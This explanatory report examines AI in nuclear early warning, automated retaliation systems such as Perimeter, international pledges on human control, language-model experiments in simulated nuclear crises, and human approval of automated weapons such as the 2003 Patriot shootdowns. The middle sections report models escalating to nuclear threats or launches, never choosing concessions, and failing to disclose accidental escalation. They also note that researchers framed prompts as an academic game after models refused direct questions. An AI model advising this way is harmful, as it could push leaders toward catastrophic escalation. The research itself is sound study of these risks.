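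AI might have prevented some of these false alarms. A system trained on many pictures of sunlit clouds might well have rejected the false launches of 1983. Software that matched radar tracks against notices of planned launches might have identified the Norwegian rocket, although a good database would be enough for that. In 1979, however, an AI system that received its data from the same computer as the screens would have detected what looked like a real attack, because the people who made the tape had intended it to look like one. Better analysis of the false data would not have helped the officers, who avoided this mistake by asking the sensor stations directly.

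The record of these alarms is biased, because researchers would not be able to study it as they do now if one had ended in a nuclear war. It is also incomplete, because the United States has published far more about its own alarms than Russia or China has about theirs.

### How much to believe an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

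Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000. The warning system detects 99% of real attacks, and it raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(attack given alarm) = P(attack and alarm) / P(alarm)

In 100 million such days, the system would detect 99 of about 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of its 10,099 alarms, or about 1%, would be real. An officer who dismissed every alarm would nearly always be right, even though the system detects almost every attack and rarely raises a false alarm.

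If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, at 1 day in 100,000, their number would fall to about 1,000. Of the 1,099 total alarms, 99 would then be real, or about 9%. This is a large improvement, but an alarm would still probably be false.

A crisis raises the chance that an alarm is real far more. If the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000 a day, about 91% of the original system's alarms would be real.

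| Situation | Chance of attack that day | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, original system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 1% |
| Ordinary day, improved system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 100,000 | 9% |
| Crisis, original system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 91% |
| Crisis, improved system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 100,000 | 99% |

The system makes no more mistakes in the crisis than before, but officers who would have dismissed a false alarm on an ordinary day now have good reason to believe it. In reality, a crisis might also bring more false alarms, as both sides move forces, hold exercises and interfere with each other's sensors. If false alarms became ten times more common, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 91% to about 50%, but nobody in the warning centre could be sure that the false alarm rate had risen.

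The improved system could also do less good than its accuracy suggests. Suppose leaders would act on 1 in 100 false alarms from the original system. The improved system raises a tenth as many, but if leaders trust it enough to act on 1 in 10, mistaken launches will be as frequent as before. The effect on the risk of war therefore depends on how much more people trust the AI as well as on how accurate it is.

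Adding a second, independent system helps much more than a tenfold improvement to a single one. If an alarm counts only when two systems like the original both raise it, a false alarm occurs on only 1 ordinary day in 100 million, and the pair still detects 98% of attacks. About 99% of these joint alarms are then real. The officers of 1979 and 1980 did something similar when they checked their screens against the sensors. Much of the benefit could disappear if one AI program processed the data from both systems.

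### What AI might improve

Few specialists reject AI in every part of the nuclear system. Shanahan thinks it could improve early warning, track an adversary's forces more consistently, help inspectors verify arms control agreements, and make warheads safer and more reliable. Many of the specialists Shaw and colleagues interviewed also hoped AI would provide better warning and more time to decide.

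If software cut detection and assessment in the missile example from five minutes to one, the president would have 14 minutes to decide instead of ten. But officers can use those five minutes to check the warning, as they did in 1979 by contacting the sensor stations. The extra time for the president would be a benefit only if the faster process kept that check or replaced it with one that is just as independent.

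Some of the safest uses of AI are far from any decision. The Federation of American Scientists suggests prioritizing maintenance, limited monitoring, help with verification, and finding software security flaws. It also wants to prevent these tools from gradually being used for more sensitive work. If a program predicts when a radar will need repair, for example, officers might later use its output to judge how far to trust that radar during an alarm, which would make the program part of the assessment.

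Shanahan lists these benefits but concludes that the dangers of much faster nuclear decisions, or of less human involvement in launches, are likely to outweigh them.

### What AI might make worse

Engineers could find and replace the faulty chip that caused the 1980 alarm. An error in a large AI model is harder to trace, because the model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers learned from data. Engineers can retrain the model on the case it got wrong, but they cannot easily show that the fault has gone or that they have not created another. Shanahan argues that the problem grows when several models pass results to one another, since a small error in one could have large and surprising effects elsewhere.

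He is also worried about AI that has no official connection to nuclear weapons. American government agencies are trying out language models for ordinary work, and the models' output can end up in intelligence assessments without being labelled as AI-written. Suppose a model summarises a hundred reports on Russian troop movements and leaves out the one explaining that they are part of an annual exercise. An analyst uses the summary, a second analyst relies on the first, and the president hears that the risk of war is high, so a false alarm would then look believable.

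In the earlier calculation, the bad summary moves the president from the ordinary day to the crisis, and so from 1% to 91%, without any change to the warning system. Tests of how well AI detects missiles would not reveal this danger. A hostile state could cause the same effect deliberately, for example with a fake recording of a foreign leader. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. That seems a sensible minimum, though officials can disclose only the uses they know about.

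AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war by speeding up decisions. One panellist at the February meeting said that slowness can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats and others time to talk to the rival state. The Pentagon, by contrast, has adopted an "AI-first" strategy that describes AI adoption as a race. If both sides use AI to act faster, neither will gain much time to think, and each will have to worry about how quickly the other can strike.

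AI might also help one state find another's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which deter attack because they are hard to find and destroy. Chernavskikh and Palayer at SIPRI, Shanahan, and the Federation of American Scientists all fear that the state whose weapons could be found might then use them early. A perfectly accurate warning system would not remove this danger, since the state would be reacting to a real weakness.

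However, an attacker would need to find nearly all of a country's nuclear weapons. If the country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of locating each one, the chance of locating all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. AI would therefore have to be extremely good at finding them before an attack made sense, but a frightened government might act well before then. Shanahan similarly argues that the mere belief that a rival is handing nuclear decisions to AI could be destabilising.

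Conventional weapons could cause the same fear. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons using targeting plans made by AI might hit nuclear facilities and provoke a nuclear response. He writes that India launched "such an attack" in its 2025 war with Pakistan, which could mean that AI chose the targets or only that the strike hit something connected with nuclear weapons. The attack did not lead to nuclear war.

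### Perimeter and automated threats

The Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear retaliation in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the Soviet leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer who operated the system. That officer would still have made the final choice, but with little information beyond what the system supplied. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

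Perimeter was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. This may have made a mistaken launch less likely in one respect, because a leader who is sure of retaliation has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs a similar system to deter an attack on Washington.

Schwartz and Horowitz worry more about an aggressive use of the same idea. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons against any NATO country that intervenes. The threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out could lead NATO to destroy Russia in retaliation and would break a strong taboo against nuclear use. If NATO intervened, a rational Russian leader would probably back down. But if a computer would launch the weapons automatically, the leader would no longer have that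 choice, and the threat might become easier to believe.

They tested this with a survey experiment, in which researchers vary a detail of a story and compare people's answers. British members of parliament and members of the public read a story about the invasion of Estonia. Automation made the Russian threat more credible and made participants more willing to back down, although one might expect people to dismiss a doomsday machine as a bluff.

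This is useful evidence about a temptation governments may face, and such studies rarely include members of parliament. But the participants were responding to a story that told them the system existed. A real Russian government would have to convince NATO that its machine worked and that nobody in Moscow could switch it off. NATO leaders would also have advice from their own intelligence services, and more time to look for a way out than a survey allows.

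Such a machine would also endanger the country that built it. If it raised a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, as in the earlier example, and fired on every alarm, a 30-day stand-off would carry about a 0.3% chance of nuclear war by mistake. The machine's threat is credible because people cannot stop it, but this also means that no one could dismiss a false alarm, as Petrov did when he doubted the satellites.

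### What states have promised

In a 2022 paper, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper did not mention AI. He adds that an early draft of an American declaration on military AI contained similar words about nuclear weapons, but the final version left them out.

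On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China's official summary made the same point, BusinessLive reported. The statement was the first of its kind by the two countries, but it was narrower than the 2022 promise because it covered only the decision and not the information used to make it.

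On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of the nuclear command, control and communications systems themselves. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies stating that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use on their own. The Assembly cannot enforce these demands.

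The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. An Assembly committee had approved the text on 6 November by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

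A country could vote against the resolution and still oppose automatic launches. France and Britain already had a policy of human control, which the resolution takes note of, and they may have objected to outside rules on their nuclear forces rather than to human control. But the vote shows that countries with nuclear weapons were unwilling to support the more detailed version, even though it was not binding.

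Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, and left the details for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). After they met there on 19 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency said Xi had called for both countries to keep AI under human control.

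Bessent's words would cover a nuclear launch, but they don't mention nuclear weapons and come from an interview rather than a joint text. In its own account, China promised greater cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

Vladimir Putin joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in a declaration the same day. The leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration. Kimball called the repeated statement positive but wanted action on disarmament.

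On 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons attended the conference. There is now wide agreement that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but no agreed way to check that one does. Kimball proposes independent audits and regular reports by military officials on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, either of which would give other governments more assurance than a promise.

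### What evidence would change minds

People who expect AI to improve warning could make a stronger case by testing it on past alarms. Armed forces hold recordings of the sunlit clouds, research rockets and equipment faults that caused false alarms, and of many real missile tests. They could run these recordings through an AI system that had never seen them and compare its judgements with those of trained officers. This would not show how the system handles an attack by hundreds of missiles, and a country might keep the results secret, but a system that did badly would clearly not be ready.

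A good service record would prove much less than it seems to. A system would have to run for about 300,000 days, or more than 800 years, without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur on fewer than 1 day in 100,000. Forty years without one would show, with the same confidence, only that they occur on fewer than about 1 day in 5,000. Sceptics are therefore right to ask for evidence on particular causes of error, and on whether the AI fails at the same time as the older systems used alongside it.

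The case that AI in nuclear command is dangerous would be stronger with a documented AI error that reached a real nuclear assessment, or with evidence that officers dismiss fewer false alarms when AI supports them. Experiments on automation bias and simulated crises offer some evidence of how people and language models might behave, but under much less pressure than in a real crisis. The worry about speed would be weaker if realistic exercises showed that leaders who received warnings sooner used the extra minutes to question them. The fear that AI could expose hidden nuclear forces depends on whether anyone can track most of a rival's submarines for weeks at a time, an ability that any navy would have strong reasons to keep secret.

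## What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tested language models only in simulated nuclear crises. The models act either as leaders who command a country's forces or as advisers who recommend a single move, and researchers count how often they choose nuclear weapons. The rates range from zero to 100%, depending on the model and the simulation's design. These results matter because even a model with no authority over weapons could shape the advice that leaders receive.

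Catastrophe again means a nuclear exchange that kills more than a million people. Many of the nuclear moves in these games would kill fewer. A tactical nuclear weapon, meant for troops or bases, might kill thousands or tens of thousands of people, while a strategic attack on cities could kill millions.

### The first games

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an influential early experiment in 2024. They tested five widely available models in a simulated world of eight countries, each run by a language model, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Over 14 simulated days, the models chose from 27 actions. Every model escalated at first, even in games that began neutrally. But peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear moves were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*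 (2026). In 2025, Xu and colleagues found much the same in 12 newer models.

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), so it provides little evidence about nuclear use. It is still valuable because most later experiments don't compare models with humans.

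### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London gave the models more room to bargain and deceive. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

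Each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intended action and separately chose the action it would really take. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions on an escalation ladder, an idea Payne took from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The ladder runs from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and nuclear threats to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game.

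Payne also included accidents. When a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider telling the other side that an escalation was accidental, but no model did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. This is discouraging if we hope AI advisers would recognise honest mistakes faster than people do.

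The table shows how often each model reached four levels of the ladder.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | "Tactical use" or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is based on only 14 appearances, with a model's game against itself counted as two. Claude reached the tactical level in 12 appearances and GPT-5.2 in nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

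Full strategic war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and a campaign of several tactical strikes, respectively, and the accident rule turned each choice into full strategic war. The second case required the largest jump the rule allowed. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these results as GPT-5.2's choices, which may have confused readers.

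Gemini made the one deliberate choice on the fourth turn of a game whose prompt included a warning of an imminent enemy strike and a statement that failure to act first meant "certain destruction". Claude received the same warning in another game. It wrote that the intelligence was uncertain and that acting on it might provoke the war Claude hoped to prevent, and it began by returning its forces to their starting positions. The prompt therefore strongly encouraged a first strike but did not make one inevitable.

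Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In nine games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. On the last turn of one game, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

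If the 14 appearances were independent, chance would produce such an uneven split only about three times in 1,000. But Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the story. The deadline scenarios included the feared first strike and a plot to overthrow the government, while the open-ended ones dealt with alliances and rising powers. A cleaner experiment would run each story twice, with and without a deadline.

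The ladder also had eight steps down, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. No model took any of them in about 650 choices. The most accommodating action the models chose was a return to the positions held before the crisis, which they did 45 times. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they may treat any concession as fatal to their reputation.

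A simpler explanation is that, under the scoring in Payne's game, a concession gave the opponent territory and earned nothing in return. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the two sides could not reach a bargain like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey, which left both countries far better off than a war would have.

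### What the 95% counts

The experiment is best known for one figure, 95%, but reports differ on what it measures. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* says that at least one tactical nuclear weapon exploded in 20 of the 21 games. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* applies the figure to threats of nuclear strikes.

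Payne's paper gives the figure of 95% twice, first for games in which both sides used nuclear signalling, such as alerts or threats, and later for games with tactical nuclear use. Both figures can be right, because each could be 20 of the 21 games. GPT-5.2's game against itself never went beyond signalling, so it had no tactical nuclear use. GPT-5.2 also did not signal in one of its 14 appearances, so that game had no mutual signalling.

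The figure for tactical use may still be too high. Payne counts every action at or above the first tactical strike on the ladder, but two of the higher steps are only threats. A state either targets major cities and demands surrender, or prepares a strategic attack and gives a last warning. A model that jumped from conventional fighting to either threat would count as having used a tactical weapon without firing one. Payne reports three strategic threats made before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold, which weakened the threats. His appendices do not list, game by game, whether anyone went on to fire a nuclear weapon. It is safest to say that 95% of the games reached the tactical level or higher, and that most of them probably involved a nuclear explosion.

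### Separate questions and unstable answers

Jensen and colleagues at the think tank CSIS and the data company Scale AI asked models separate questions instead of running a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by varying which country the model was advising and adding sentences about the stakes. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

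For escalation, a model could recommend none, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of answers chose one of the two nuclear options, and nearly all of these were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

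These figures are much less alarming than Payne's, but recommending a nuclear threat is still risky. Jensen and colleagues worry that AI advisers could make such threats seem normal by recommending them so readily.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A fairly consistent model can still score this low, because one that gives its usual answer 85% of the time will give it five times in a row only about 44% of the time. But the disagreements were often serious. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek's model, the figure was 42%.

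Part of this variation arises because language models generate each word partly at random, and the researchers used a setting that kept this randomness. A different setting could make the answers more repeatable without making them better. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

The models' choices also varied by country: on average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Some of the variation could reflect real strategy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. It could also mean that models would predict more nuclear threats from North Korea than the evidence supports. Jensen and colleagues rightly say they cannot separate these explanations with their design.

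The main test was multiple choice, so it may have missed compromises that models would offer if they could write freely. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. In the arms control cases, they proposed cooperation with conditions.

### A strike that nobody could answer

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), by Rian Touchent of Sorbonne University and the French research institute Inria, removed the danger of retaliation by giving only one country nuclear weapons. Touchent told nine models to advise that country, Alpha, which was competing with Beta for an invented resource. The first nine rounds were fixed in advance, and each model chose only Alpha's last move. A nuclear launch would eliminate Beta and win the game immediately.

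Touchent presented the task as an academic game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about nuclear use. He wrote in the prompt that the model's leaders expected it to win, and he did not mention civilians or ethics. In one version Alpha was losing badly and could win only by launching, in a second the two sides were level, and in the third Alpha was far ahead and had no need to launch.

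He ran each version 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table gives launch rates for six of the models, first in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10%, 0% | 33%, 0% | 7%, 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
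| Gemini Flash 3 | 93%, 97% | 88%, 97% | 79%, 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

The other three models, from Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, launched in at least 83% of runs in every version and language. Japanese reduced launches only in models that already held back in some English runs. Other languages could make launches more likely. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro launched in 53% of English runs but 100% of French and Portuguese ones.

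Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately, using Claude Sonnet and the version in which Alpha was winning. The language of the reasoning had the larger effect. With an English prompt, the launch rate was 93% when the model was told to reason in English and 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rate was 80% with English reasoning and 7% with Japanese reasoning.

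These results are harder to interpret because telling Sonnet to write its analysis in English also changed how often it launched. Without any instruction about how to reason, it launched in 40% of the English runs. The instruction raised that rate by 53 percentage points, which is about as large as the effect of switching to Japanese. A developer could add a similar instruction to a product without expecting it to affect nuclear advice.

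Touchent suggests that nuclear weapons are associated with their victims in Japanese text, so reasoning in Japanese brings moral language with it. Sonnet's English runs of the winning version give this some support, since it launched in one of the 13 runs where it used moral words and 11 of the 17 where it used none. But a model that is about to hold back may use moral words to justify doing so, and "Hiroshima" in Japanese appears only once in 8,646 records of the models' reasoning. Claude Opus also translated the prompts, which might have affected the Claude models' results, though less obviously Gemini's.

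### Why the rates differ so much

All three of these experiments included GPT-5.2, so the choice of model cannot explain the whole gap between them.

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues | Touchent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's task | lead a country for up to 40 turns | recommend one of five options | choose the final move |
| Reward for force | usually gains territory | none | a launch wins at once |
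| The rate is a share of | appearances in games | answers | answers |
| GPT-5.2's rate | 17% without a deadline, 100% with one | under 2% | 93% to 100% |

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted nuclear use. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 choices, and a single choice at the tactical nuclear level was enough for the whole game to count. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of such games would include at least one use.

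Payne's own data show the same effect. His appendix counts 28 choices at the tactical level or higher that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 choices, or about 11%. Headlines reported only the share of games with such a choice, which was 95%.

The rewards probably explain much of the rest. In Touchent's game, a launch was certain to succeed and carried no penalty. A model that launches there is following its instructions to win, which is a bad sign for a nuclear adviser but isn't evidence that it would take a real risk. Payne's models did face retaliation, but the program counted only lost forces and territory, not civilian deaths, so a country could still win after losing its cities.

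In some of the benchmark's prompts, Jensen and colleagues added that the crisis endangered the country's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use by only four percentage points, so frightening language alone seems unlikely to explain the change in Payne's games. A deadline that made defeat certain after a fixed turn is a more plausible cause, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

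Models can sound quite peaceful under other rules. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four simulations of real-world crises. The models made similar choices to the humans at first but later diverged, and their explanations stressed stability, coordination and lower risk. Changing the task can evidently make models behave cooperatively or ruthlessly, so a single "rate of nuclear use" for language models is not meaningful.

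### Evidence about models or about leaders

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to calling these experiments war games. Ankit Panda studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie runs war games at the University of California, Berkeley. In their view, a war game is a way to study human judgement under pressure, whereas two language models playing each other produce data about language models. Officers bring professional habits, fears and private knowledge to a war game, and afterwards they explain what they were thinking.

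They also doubt that the models' aggression is surprising. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing their threats. The doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the training data.

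This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If published strategy determined the result, models that had learned from similar books should behave alike, and the same model should not change so much when given a deadline or a different language. Later training, in which developers reward the kind of answers that human raters prefer, probably matters as well. Payne suggests in his paper that this training made GPT-5.2 cautious by default, and that the caution gave way when defeat was certain. Panda and Reddie attribute nearly the opposite view to him, that the training makes models escalate.

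Models can recommend restraint when the format allows it and the rules do not punish it. In the benchmark, Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford, said "It’s almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation", and added that nobody really knows why, according to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*. Gemini's result suggests that her description is too sweeping.

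Payne accepts that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos. But he says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that models are already used for decision support, where they advise human strategists and shape their discussions. If so, governments need data about language models, because a model's tendencies affect the advice it gives.

Panda and Reddie are right that these games cannot predict what a president would do. This is an especially serious problem for the mass simulation of crises that Leo Keay proposed in his essay for RUSI. If the simulated leaders never make a concession, the results will exaggerate the danger in crises that real leaders would settle by making one. The objection is much weaker when the question is whether a particular model should brief a general.

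Payne's reply assumes that advice from a biased model changes what people decide, which none of these experiments tested. An experienced commander might ignore a reckless recommendation, or react against it and become more cautious. Kimball's worry about the options that software leaves out may matter more, because a missing concession is harder to notice than a call for a nuclear strike.

### A more telling test

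The missing experiment would have people make the decisions. Researchers could give serving or retired officials the same simulated crises and randomly assign them briefings from a language model, briefings from human staff, or only the raw reports. They could compare the officials' decisions and the options they considered across the three groups. The crises should include false alarms and cases where a compromise would leave both countries better off.

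Such a test would need many participants. Suppose 10% of officials recommend a nuclear threat without a model and 20% do with one. Researchers would need about 200 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A test with three groups would need about 600 officials, which may be more than anyone can recruit. A smaller study could still measure more common effects, such as whether officials who read the model's briefing think of fewer concessions.

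Jensen and colleagues also want experts to answer their benchmark questions, so that readers can compare the models with people. They recommend testing the complete system an organisation plans to use, because its instructions, documents and software tools can change the underlying model's behaviour. Touchent's results suggest testing in different languages too. Testers should run each prompt many times, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

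A model should not pass an evaluation just because it rarely recommends using nuclear weapons. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was so predictably restrained that its opponents kept escalating against it, and it did not adjust even when its reasoning identified the problem. A good adviser would have to tell a false alarm from a real attack, and recognise when restraint is calming a crisis and when an opponent is exploiting that restraint.

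## Does human approval catch errors in AI-aided weapons?

The experiments with simulated nuclear crises did not include a person who might reject a model's bad advice. Conventional weapons provide some evidence about whether people catch such errors. Armed forces have used software to identify targets for decades, and official inquiries have examined how people approved some of its mistakes.

Catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 50 people, the lower of the two thresholds that the Forecasting Research Institute used. A strike on one badly chosen target can kill that many. A war that began with automated weapons firing on each other could kill far more.

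### How much a weapon does on its own

Some weapons need a person's approval before each attack. Others attack unless a person stops them in time. A few search for a target and attack it without human input after launch.

| What the weapon does | What people still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for approval | choose or confirm each target | semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine |
| Attacks unless stopped | watch, and cancel in time | Patriot air defence missiles in automatic mode |
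| Selects and attacks alone | decide when and where to launch it | Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for radars and dives into them |

Camouflage still limits what weapons can do alone. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones for Ukraine, said automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged (Military Times, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026). Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that SIPRI says will reportedly operate autonomously, though this may mean only that it steers itself.

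Much of the AI used in recent wars supports decisions rather than forming part of a weapon. The American Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, classifies targets, and recommends weapons to use against them. Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva also combine battlefield data and make recommendations (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). A person approves the attack, but the software has already influenced which targets that person considers.

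### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The software compared every radar track with criteria that engineers had written for each kind of threat, so it was rule-based automation rather than AI that learns from data.

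The British inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), reconstructs the first case. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards a base in Kuwait. Its descent matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have.

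The battery then sent a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, and received no reply. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that gave the airmen no warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used.

The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio link through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They fired and killed both airmen.

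If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The inquiry listed the criteria, the training, poor communications and the rules for firing among the causes. American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

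On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to the American findings in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, and the pilot was killed. The findings did not explain why the operators mistook an aircraft for a faster missile. But both batteries were tracking the same aircraft with the same kind of system, so they may have made the same error for the same reason, and the second report may not have been independent confirmation of the first.

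American Patriot units engaged eleven targets in the invasion. Nine were Iraqi missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. Such mistakes were still rare compared with the number of flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, or one shootdown for every 20,500. The share of mistaken engagements was high because there were few real targets, as with nuclear false alarms.

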